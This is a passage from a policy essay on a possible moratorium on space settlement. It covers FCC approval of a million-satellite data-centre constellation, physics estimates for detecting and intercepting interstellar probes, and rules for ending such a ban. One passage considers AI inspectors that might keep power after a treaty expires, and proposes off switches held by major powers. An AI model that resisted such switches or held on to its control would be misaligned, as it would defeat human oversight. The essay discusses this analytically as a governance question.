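The FCC's rules also encourage companies to build quickly. SpaceX asked to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines. But the FCC requires it to have one satellite operating by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or its authorisation will lapse, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). Such deadlines stop companies from hoarding unused permissions. Under a moratorium they would do harm because they push companies to expand quickly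 to keep their rights, much as the rule on effective occupation pushed colonial powers in Africa.

### Four cases

The table applies each limit to four projects. The energy and mass thresholds are invented. The asteroid factory starts with 1,000 tons of machinery and a million watts of power, and doubles every month.

| Limit | Starmind | Lunar mine | Self-copying asteroid factory | Small interstellar science probe |
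|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance: nothing may leave the solar system | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Energy: a billionth of the Sun's output | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for about three years | Allowed |
| Mass: a billion tons of material from space | Allowed | Allowed unless it is huge | Allowed for about 20 months | Allowed |
| Self-replication: no site may make all its own parts | Allowed | Allowed while it needs parts from Earth | Banned | Allowed |
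| Purpose: science only | Banned | Banned if it sells what it digs up | Banned unless it passes as an experiment | Allowed |
| Legal effect: nothing creates a claim | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The distance limit does badly here because it bans the harmless probe and permits the factory, which is by far the most dangerous of the four. The limit on self-replication gives the most sensible results but is one of the hardest to check.

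### Useful now, decisive later

SpaceX's Starmind constellation passes most of these tests easily. The FCC has approved only the radio links that the satellites would use as a backup to their lasers, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must also get a final debris plan approved before it puts any satellites above 600 km. Every satellite in the layout it submitted in March would fly higher than that.

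The network would also be fairly easy to reverse. Wall's *Green light for Starmind* (2026) says that SpaceX's next-generation Starlink satellites should last about five years. If Starmind satellites last as long, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 a day, all built on Earth, and most of the network would stop working within five years of the last launch. A factory that makes its own spare parts could keep running without launches from Earth.

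Starmind could still affect who expands later. SpaceX's first design carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment (Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*), so a million satellites would carry 120 gigawatts. If they worked, they could give their owner a lead in AI, which would allow it to build self-copying factories before anyone else. They would also pay for rockets. Musk says that data centres in space will fund bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and "ultimately expansion to the universe". A data centre on the ground could create the same lead, though, and no space treaty would cover it.

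The main difficulty with drawing any line inside the solar system is that each step is useful and looks like a modest extension of the one before. A company might build satellites on the Moon because launching them from there is cheaper. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes Musk on using lunar resources for this purpose. The company might then build a second factory to make spare parts for the first. By the time a regulator could show that one company was about to outgrow everyone else, that company might be supplying much of the world's computing power, and governments would be reluctant to shut it down.

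Regulators aren't looking for this problem either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), Amazon's satellite company, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the plan over concerns that included collisions and the disposal of old satellites. Those concerns are good reasons to regulate satellites, but a company could address all of them and still capture most of the Sun's energy.

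### Near the Earth or at the edge?

A strict line near the Earth, such as a ban on all industry beyond Earth orbit, would leave plenty of time to react. Nobody could disguise the construction of a swarm as mining, because mining would be banned too. But the ban would forbid much harmless activity to prevent a danger that may be decades away, and governments that expected to profit from the Moon would probably refuse to join. It also wouldn't stop a country from multiplying its industry on Earth until it was far ahead of everyone else, and then leaving the treaty.

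The best time to propose such a line may already have passed. Blue Origin is waiting for permission to launch its own data centres, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). China put a computing satellite into orbit in September, and Google launched a test satellite with four AI chips in October. A line low enough to stop these projects would antagonise several of the companies and governments whose support a moratorium needs most.

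A ban that applied only outside the solar system would interfere with almost nothing today, since no one has a business plan that depends on reaching another star by 2040. It would also protect nearly all of the reachable universe. But it would offer much less protection once one party controlled the Sun. That party could obey the ban for as long as it liked while building better probes, then launch them when no one was strong enough to stop it. The ban works only if several parties still have comparable power when someone wants to break it.

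Governments could combine these lines. They could adopt MacAskill's clause now, with an exemption for probes that can't brake, and allow industry inside the solar system as long as its chips came from Earth. Anyone who wanted to build a factory that didn't rely on chips from Earth would need the other parties' agreement, and a cap on each country's share of the Sun's energy would apply even then. None of this activity would count towards a claim. Under these rules, Starmind and a lunar mine could go ahead, but the self-copying factory would need the other parties' agreement first.

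The combination would still fail if one country's industry on Earth pulled far ahead, or if inspectors missed a chip plant. The cap would be the hardest part to negotiate, because the leading country would give up the most. MacAskill recommends promoting norms for small uses of space resources that would also work well for very large uses. A cap fits that advice, because it would hardly affect anyone today but would restrict an industry large enough to surround the Sun.

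## Could a ban on launches be enforced?

Unlike a hidden chip plant, which inspectors can shut down when they find it, a probe can't be called back once it has left. Enforcers would therefore have to find the launcher before anyone used it. Their search would be easier because sending anything at a large fraction of the speed of light takes an enormous amount of energy.

### How much energy a launch takes

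The energy of a moving probe is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here m is the probe's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. At half the speed of light γ is 1.15, and at 99% it is 7.09. A 30-gram replicator would need about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ joules to reach the lower speed and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ to reach the higher one. A large one-gigawatt power station would take about five days to supply the energy for the slower launch and six months for the faster one.

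That is surprisingly little, but the launcher would normally also have to accelerate a braking rocket. The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's probe masses and their assumption that the launcher wastes half its energy. It leaves out the energy needed to make antimatter.

| Probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of motion (joules) | Time for a one-gigawatt station to supply the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
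| Replicator alone, 30 g | 50% | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10 days |
| Replicator alone, 30 g | 99% | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 year |
| With antimatter rocket, 5 kg | 99% | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 170 years |
| With fission rocket, 35 tons | 50% | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 31,000 years |

The fission probe would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half. The antimatter probe looks much easier, but it would need a kilogram or more of antimatter, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram.

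These figures depend heavily on the speed of the rockets' exhaust. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass* credits Oliver Habryka with noticing that Armstrong and Sandberg assume almost all the energy from fission goes into the exhaust. If the exhaust came out half as fast, the probe would need about a million times as much fuel, and its mass would rise from 35 tons to tens of millions of tons. A probe that heavy would be much harder to launch in secret.

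But a violator might not need a rocket to slow its probe. Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic sails, which would brake the probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field. They leave sails out because they want to show that settlement is possible without them. Enforcers would have to assume that sails work, since a good one might bring the energy needed back down towards the first two rows.

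### Would anyone notice the launcher?

In today's economy, a launcher for the fission probe would be impossible to hide. Even very small probes take a lot of power to launch. Slashdot describes a proposal to boost thousands of gram-scale probes with a 100-gigawatt laser, which would use as much power as a hundred large power stations produce.

If the economy used a million times as much energy as today, most of it would have to be in space, because that is more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Launching the fission probe would take about 50 seconds of the economy's energy use. As a share of total energy use, that is like diverting the output of one large power station for eleven days today. A foreign intelligence agency might not notice a diversion of that size, although the station's owner would.

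However, the launcher would also need a long runway. If it accelerates the probe at a constant rate a, the runway's length is (γ − 1)c²/a. To reach half the speed of light at a thousand times the Earth's gravity, the probe would need a runway about as long as the distance from the Sun to Saturn. At a million times the Earth's gravity, the runway would still be about 1.4 million km long, almost four times the distance to the Moon. The launch would then take 18 seconds, and a 35-ton probe would draw more power than the entire larger economy produced.

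A laser would need no barrel, but its beam would have to stay on the probe for the same distance. A launcher on the Moon that only sent satellites into space would need to reach about 2.4 km per second, which would take a few kilometres of track. Inspectors should therefore be able to tell an ordinary cargo launcher from an interstellar one. They would have more trouble with lasers, because a company could build many of them to beam power around the solar system and later point them all at one sail.

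### How hard would it be to catch a probe?

The table shows how far a probe would get before a pursuer set out, and how fast the pursuer would have to go to catch it before it reached Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light years away.

| Head start | Distance at 50% of light speed | Pursuer's speed | Distance at 99% of light speed | Pursuer's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 540 million km | Just over 50% | 1.1 billion km | Just over 99% |
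| 1 day | 13 billion km | 50.02% | 26 billion km | 99.06% |
| 1 year | 0.5 light years | 56% | 0.99 light years | Impossible |

Neptune is about 4.5 billion km from the Sun, so either probe would be far beyond it by the end of the first day. If the faster probe had a head start of more than about 16 days, a pursuer would have to travel faster than light to catch it in time.

Catching the slower probe would take much less energy than launching it, because an interceptor doesn't have to stop. A one-kilogram interceptor moving at 56% of the speed of light would have about a 25,000th of the energy of the fission probe. Hitting the probe would be the hard part. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine packing it so tightly that it presents only a square centimetre to oncoming dust. If the probe changed its sideways speed by one metre per second just as the interceptor left, it would be about 240,000 km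 off its original course by the time they were due to meet. The interceptor would need to find a cold, tiny object and steer towards it at a speed that left almost no time for corrections.

Slow probes create a different problem because they don't need a launcher. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fission rocket could take a replicator up to 1% of the speed of light and slow it down again with fuel and an engine that together weigh only about two-thirds as much as the replicator. Such a ship could look like an ordinary cargo ship bound for the outer solar system. But it would need more than 400 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Someone who learned of the launch a century later could still catch the ship in about two years at half the speed of light, if they could find it.

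For distant targets, the other parties could also send a slightly faster probe later and arrive first, as long as they knew about the launch.

### Where could enforcers step in?

Governments could intervene earliest by controlling the AI and robotics that would build everything else. If they inspected each other's AI chips, as they do in the AI Futures Project's scenario, they would also have a good idea of who might soon build self-copying factories. But the same chips run much of the economy, so restricting them to protect other galaxies would be very expensive. Governments could no longer intervene at this stage once advanced AI was widely available.

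Inspectors could next monitor industry in space, looking for fuel stockpiles and for factories that no longer need parts from Earth. A fission probe would carry about 30 tons of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough to make a bomb possible, so one probe would hold enough for about 1,200 bombs. Governments would want to know about that stockpile whatever they thought about space. A cheat who used fusion or a magnetic sail would avoid the uranium check.

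The launcher itself is probably the best target for enforcement, because it has few innocent uses. It would also be a powerful weapon. A 35-ton probe moving at half the speed of light would hit a planet with the energy of about 116,000 megatons of TNT, more than ten times that of all the world's nuclear weapons. Fear of such a weapon might persuade governments to open their launchers to inspection even if they didn't care about other galaxies. *Space governance problem profile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration already licenses the launch and re-entry of rockets and suggests that the agency's rules might one day influence settlement beyond Earth.

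Departure is the last opportunity and the worst, since enforcers would have seconds or hours to act.

Nuclear agreements show that rivals can check on each other, but most of them leave more room for error than a launch ban would. Sensors in other countries can record the tremors from an underground nuclear test, and an interstellar launch would also give off signals, such as waste heat, that its owner couldn't completely hide. But a test ban can work even if others catch a violator only after the test, because they can still punish it and one test rarely changes the balance of power. Treaties that limit missiles can likewise tolerate a few hidden ones. Nuclear safeguards are a closer model for a launch ban, since inspectors track uranium and plutonium so that they can warn others before anyone has built a bomb.

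### Could one country close space to everyone else?

Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether someone could leave Earth and then fill the orbits around it with debris to stop others from following. It estimates that a rocket heading for deep space currently has about a one in two million chance of a mission-ending collision, because it spends only about eight minutes in the crowded region.

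Accidental debris probably wouldn't trap anyone on Earth. In one of Moorhouse's pessimistic cases, collisions break up far more satellites than are now in orbit, making space 500,000 times more dangerous. Even then, about 78% of launches would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

Deliberate debris could be much worse. A rocket's chance of getting through falls exponentially as the expected number of fatal hits rises. If that number were ten, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance that one succeeded. Moorhouse says that 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized particles could produce ten expected fatal hits, but his formula gives about 59,000 tons. He seems to have misconverted kilograms to tons, so his cost estimates also look ten times too low. At his price of $1,000 per kilogram, launching the debris would cost about $59 billion, which a large country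 could still afford.

Shielding would help escaping rockets a lot. A thin sheet of metal in front of a rocket would shatter a fast particle and spread the fragments over the wall behind it. Moorhouse calculates that the wall could be less than a centimetre thick, only slightly thicker than many rocket tanks. If shields stopped 99% of the particles, an average of ten fatal hits per rocket would fall to 0.1, and about nine launches in ten would succeed. He concludes that escaping rockets would probably have the advantage.

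He also doubts that the plan makes sense. Other countries would see hundreds of launches carrying sand and could attack the launch sites or send up their own spacecraft before the sand blocked the way. A country strong enough to defeat all of them could probably dominate Earth directly. Throwing dust from a base on the Moon would not be much easier, because each load would have to slow down to stay in low orbit, which would take three to six months of repeatedly skimming the atmosphere.

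Moorhouse briefly considers whether the world might deliberately fill orbit with debris to stop anyone leaving Earth for a while, and finds this very implausible. The debris would be most likely to damage satellites, including those that governments use to check arms-control agreements. Creating debris would be a bad way to enforce a moratorium because it would destroy many of the inspectors' instruments while leaving anyone already in space free to expand.

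Moorhouse leaves out sabotage, missiles that hit rockets on the way up, and weapons in orbit, but says they could prove far more effective than debris at stopping launches. In the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, one commenter imagines a grid of laser satellites. They would have constant sunlight and no air in the way, while a rocket climbing towards them would be large, fragile and easy to hit. But the defenders would have to spread their satellites around the planet, the commenter adds, while the people below could launch everything at one spot.

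Such a grid would enforce a launch ban very well, and for that reason it would be extremely dangerous. Whoever controlled it could shoot down every rocket except their own, so a country that built it to stop anyone from claiming the universe first could use it to do so itself.

### Who would enforce the ban?

Rival states are the most natural inspectors, because each would have a strong reason to look for cheating and would trust its own telescopes more than the others' promises. They could also respond to a launch with one of their own. If one country launched a probe at Andromeda and another launched one a day later that was about one part in a billion faster, the second probe would arrive first. A country that expected such a response would gain little by cheating.

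But every country would need a launcher ready, which is what the ban is supposed to prevent. A false alarm could then end the moratorium in a day, as each country launched for fear that the others already had. Mutual monitoring also stops working if one country becomes much stronger than the rest, or if the two leading countries agree to cheat.

An international body would make collusion harder and give smaller countries findings they could trust. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, looks for institutional solutions to the geopolitical risks of space expansion. Moorhouse suggests inspecting payloads under an agreement like those the IAEA enforces, and thinks this could work for debris because thousands of tons of it would be hard to hide. A 30-gram replicator would be much harder to find. If inspectors did find one on an American or Chinese ship, they would have no army to enforce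 the ban.

AI systems could examine far more factories and telescope images than people could. They could also keep a company's other secrets private by reporting only whether they had found a forbidden machine. Forethought's guards would travel with the settlers, but an AI inspector under a moratorium would stay in the solar system, where people could repair it or switch it off. It would still need reliable instructions, and every party would want to check its code.

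It is probably safest to keep inspection separate from the use of force. Each major power could run its own AI inspectors, and an international body could compare and publish the results. Several parties would have to agree before anyone disabled a launcher. Reaching agreement would be far too slow once a launch had begun, so they would have to act while the launcher was still under construction.

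### What if one probe got away?

The other parties could lose very little or almost everything from one secret launch, and a probe sent to a nearby star would be much worse for them than one sent to another galaxy.

Suppose the ban lasts a century, all probes travel at nearly the speed of light, and a replicator needs 40 years to turn a star's resources into new launches, as Sandberg assumes. A cheat secretly sends one probe to Andromeda at the start. The probe's descendants would set off from there about 2.5 million years later. The other parties' probes would leave the Sun after the ban and go straight to their targets, so they would reach nearly all of them first. The cheat's probes would win only in a narrow cone behind Andromeda, which covers about one 80,000th of the sky and contains about 240,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. They wouldn't even get most of Andromeda if the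 other parties sent enough probes to settle all of it at once.

If the cheat sent the probe to Alpha Centauri instead, its descendants could start launching to other galaxies in less than 50 years, with half a century of the ban left. Since Alpha Centauri is only 4.4 light years away, they would reach galaxies in every direction before the other parties' probes. The same is true for any star within about 30 light years. Unless the others noticed early or later built faster probes, this single violation would defeat the ban.

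The others might not notice a cheat in time. If the cheat's swarm of solar collectors doubled every eight months, it would block 1% of the star's light about four years and five months before it was complete. The light would take almost that long to reach us, leaving only a few weeks' warning. More sensitive telescopes might add several years of warning, but that would help only if the others had launchers ready or could build them quickly.

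The most dangerous targets are therefore also the easiest to watch, since only a few hundred star systems lie within 30 light years. The parties could point telescopes at all of them and send probes that carry cameras but cannot stop past the most suspicious. They might also be tempted to occupy those systems themselves. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) argues that escape would be fairly easy for any reasonably large group in space, but that others could prevent it by expanding first. A joint mission to occupy the nearby systems would breach the moratorium to protect the rest of the universe. If one country did it alone, the others would have good reason to treat it as the launch they had agreed to prevent.

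## When claims count as settled and how a moratorium would end

Even if nobody broke the ban, it would have to end at some point. Supporters want a moratorium to last until claims are settled, which could mean any of four things:

- The main powers have signed an agreement.
- Everyone whom the agreement affects has consented to it.
- People know who owns what, and someone can enforce it.
- People have thought hard enough about what to do with the universe.

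A signed agreement can lack the consent of most of the people it affects, as the Treaty of Tordesillas did when Spain and Portugal signed it without asking anyone else. Rights that everyone consents to may still be unenforceable. All 8 billion people might agree on equal shares, and a superintelligence might still ignore them, as *on owning galaxies* predicts. Enforceable rights can also be foolish. If the world auctioned the galaxies next year and sent a guard with every probe, the guards would enforce the results of the auction, including any mistakes.

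Thinking for long enough wouldn't produce an agreement. *Liberalism Forever* considers a long reflection that a superintelligent AI completes in an hour. Forcing everyone to obey the AI would be illiberal, but if it could only argue for its conclusions, it might persuade very few people.

Reflection might also never finish. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies yet, and that fixing the flaws will take a long time and may fail. A moratorium that waited for humans to fix them could last forever. It would be more sensible to lift the ban once the countries able to expand had signed, the rights were enforceable, and people who couldn't sign had a protected share. Owners could keep thinking about what to do with their galaxies after that, although any rules meant to restrain distant settlers would have to be ready before the settlers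 left.

### Five ways to end a ban

In an invented scenario, governments adopt a ban in 2040. Country A leads in robotics and would have an 80% chance of winning a race that began immediately. Country B is catching up, so A's chance falls by 1.5 percentage points a year until it reaches 50% in 2060. Each country wants as many galaxies as possible and won't accept a share smaller than its chance of winning.

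A therefore gains if the ban ends early, and B gains from delay. Each year of delay is worth about 300 million galaxies to B, while only about three galaxies move out of reach. The two countries will fight much harder over the timing than humanity's loss from delay would justify.

| Exit rule | What happens in 2050 if A and B still disagree | How they behave before then |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date of 2050 | The ban ends and they race | A stalls, and both prepare to launch |
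| Ten-year term, renewable if both agree | A refuses to renew, so they race | A stalls, and B offers concessions |
| List of conditions | The ban continues until every condition is met | A says everything is ready, and B finds problems |
| Two-thirds vote of 99 members to end the ban | The ban continues unless 66 members vote to end it | Both try to buy votes |
| Release in stages, starting with 1% of galaxies | They compete for 1%, and the rest stays closed | Both prepare to launch, but with less at stake |

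The effect of the renewable term depends on what happens if the two countries can't agree on what to do when it expires. If the ban continued until both agreed to end it, as the Antarctic mining ban does when members disagree, B could keep it in force by refusing. Negotiators should therefore worry more about this default than about whether the term is ten years or twenty.

A list of conditions gives B the same power if B can block one of them. For example, if the treaty required a working inspection system, B could keep inspectors out of its factories. The parties would need conditions that no single country can block, and someone other than A or B to decide whether they have been met.

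A country could buy votes by promising a very small share of what it stood to gain. B needs only 34 countries to keep the ban in place, and could promise each of them a thousand galaxies. Less than an hour of delay would gain B enough to make up for the galaxies it promised. A might also leave the treaty if it lost the vote, so a supermajority rule works only if the strongest country would accept defeat.

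Releasing territory in stages reduces the stakes, but distant galaxies should be released first, because a settler at a nearby star could soon take what the parties had held back.

### Laws that expire

MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that AGI could make commitments binding indefinitely, so people should avoid making permanent ones before they know what they are doing. He thinks this is especially important for decisions about space resources and the rights of AI systems.

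Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison. "The earth belongs always to the living generation", he wrote, so no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would die within about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that long. He didn't think a right to repeal laws was enough, because factions and corrupt legislators could block repeal even when most people wanted it. A country that profits from a moratorium could block its repeal in the same way.

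Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a temporary agreement that worked. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat to build a global network of communications satellites. The United States had the best technology and got 60.1% of the votes, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, but it still needed some support from other members on important decisions. The United States promised to renegotiate later in return for a quick deal on these favorable terms.

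The new talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management of the network away from COMSAT, a company the US government had created. The United States had signed even though it expected to lose its dominant position.

Intelsat's members had a deadline for starting new talks, but the network kept running while they negotiated. A moratorium could use the same arrangement, although its leading country would have less reason to cooperate than the United States did. The United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. A country about to settle the universe might not need anything from other countries, and it would be giving up far more than votes in a satellite company.

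A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require its members to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. A space treaty could likewise set a deadline of five years after someone builds the first factory in space that needs no parts from Earth, with a fixed backstop date in case nobody builds one.

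### Twenty years for whom?

MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's term in "subjective" time, so that it would end after a certain amount of computation. If AI systems thought a thousand times faster than people, a 20-year ban would last 20,000 subjective years for them. They might answer every question about the galaxies in the first month, then wait nearly two decades for permission to act. A ban of 20 subjective years would end in about a week, before most people had heard the arguments.

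Computation would also be an unreliable way to time the end of the ban. Suppose the ban ended once the world had done 20 times as much computation as in the ban's first year. If annual computation doubled every year, the ban would last only a little over four years. A, which wants the ban to end, could shorten it further by building data centres and running useless calculations.

The parties could require both a minimum number of years and a minimum amount of computation spent on the questions they had agreed to study. People would then have time to understand the results, and the ban couldn't expire before anyone had done the work. But someone would have to check which computations counted, and B would have a reason to keep that work from starting.

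### A ban that never lets go

In the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson fears that people might never be able to end a long reflection. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more control than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war, and whoever had that control would effectively be a world government. People would get used to a static world of philosophical discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

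*Liberalism Forever* points out that if people wanted to finish reflecting before society changed radically, they might have to stop even modest economic growth. An economy that grew by 3% a year would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years.

However, Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a ban on interstellar launches lasting a few decades would fit that description. One respondent doubted that governments could hold back a technology people strongly wanted for themselves, such as a cure for ageing, but thought they might delay expensive technologies that offered individuals little. This suggests that a ban on probes to other galaxies would be easier to enforce than a limit on industry in the solar system, which would need much harsher enforcement because many people would expect to get rich from breaking it.

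Another reply is that endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future full of suffering. That may be true, but it supports a moratorium only if the moratorium makes those outcomes less likely. Stopping launches would do very little to stop a hostile AI on Earth.

Advanced AI makes Hanson's worry more serious. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses the possibility of extremely stable institutions, which could preserve democracy or badly chosen values. *Liberalism Forever* doubts that this would happen in a free society, because permanent lock-in seems to require an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and none has ever existed. But a body that could stop every launch on Earth and in space might become the first such institution.

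An expiry clause would help only if the enforcers couldn't control the renewal vote. Suppose the ban came up for renewal every 20 years. If each vote had an even chance of passing, the ban would have about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving ten votes. If the enforcers could raise each vote's chance of passing to 95%, the ban's chance of surviving would be about 60%.

The parties could instead design the AI inspectors to shut down when the treaty expired and let each major power hold an off switch, as Forethought proposes for the data centres of an international AGI project. This would prevent the inspectors from keeping power, but it would also let any major power switch them off in order to cheat. Requiring two or three powers to act together would make it harder for the inspectors to keep power and for a cheating country to disable them.

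### Setting a date for the race

A ban with a known end date has the opposite problem, because each side has a reason to launch just before the ban ends. If it ended at midnight on 1 January 2050, A and B would spend the 2040s getting ready to launch. A might launch a day early, since B was about to launch anyway. B would foresee this and plan to launch two days early, and so on. MacAskill's point that rivals cooperate more easily when they meet repeatedly is much weaker if both know which round is the last.

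Madison saw a similar danger in Jefferson's proposal. He replied in 1790 that if the laws behind property rights kept expiring, people who wanted to restore the old distribution would struggle violently with people who wanted a new one. People who lost a race for the galaxies might have no second chance, whereas those who expected to lose in Madison's scenario could at least try to change the law again.

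The date would be much less dangerous if missing it led to a default division of the universe. 80,000 Hours recommends working out in advance how to allocate property in space or resolve disputes over it. If A and B hadn't agreed on anything better by 2050, each could get the share they had fixed in 2040, and the ban on taking other people's galaxies would continue. B would then gain nothing by delaying, nor would A gain by letting the talks fail, unless A planned to break the treaty.

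The parties would still have to agree on the default. In the scenario, A would demand about 80% of the universe in return for signing in 2040, which is another reason to negotiate before a leader emerges.

### Who has to agree?

Future generations can't sign any agreement made now. Jefferson's principle that one generation may not make permanent laws gives them some protection from a permanent ban. It also counts against permanent ownership, because it is hard to see why a generation bound by that principle may hand out galaxies forever. A reserve for later generations would partly answer this objection, as long as the present owners couldn't vote to take it.

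Digital minds may be able to sign, but their consent could be worthless, because an AI trained not to demand rights might agree to receive nothing. MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems this way so that the companies can keep owning them.

If every AI had a vote, however, A could make billions of AI copies that wanted the ban to end. *Liberalism Forever* suggests denying votes to AIs built to serve a particular person, because they would only duplicate that person's vote, and perhaps capping other AIs' total share of the vote. Such limits seem necessary at first, but they would be deeply unfair if AIs turned out to be most of the people in the world. The parties should therefore review the limits regularly, even if they make them hard to change.

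Some people will want no expansion at all. If settlement required everyone's consent, any one of them could block it forever. MacAskill asks how many star systems people should leave as nature reserves, which suggests a compromise. If 5% of people wanted the universe left alone, the parties could set aside 5% of the galaxies, or about a billion. Someone would have to keep settlers out, but people who value wilderness would get a great deal of it.

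That offer would not satisfy everyone. People who fear that a distant settlement could trigger vacuum decay would be no safer if they were given a billion empty galaxies, and people who fear mass suffering would still expect it in the other 95%. Both groups object to what settlers might do, so a bigger share would not address their objection.
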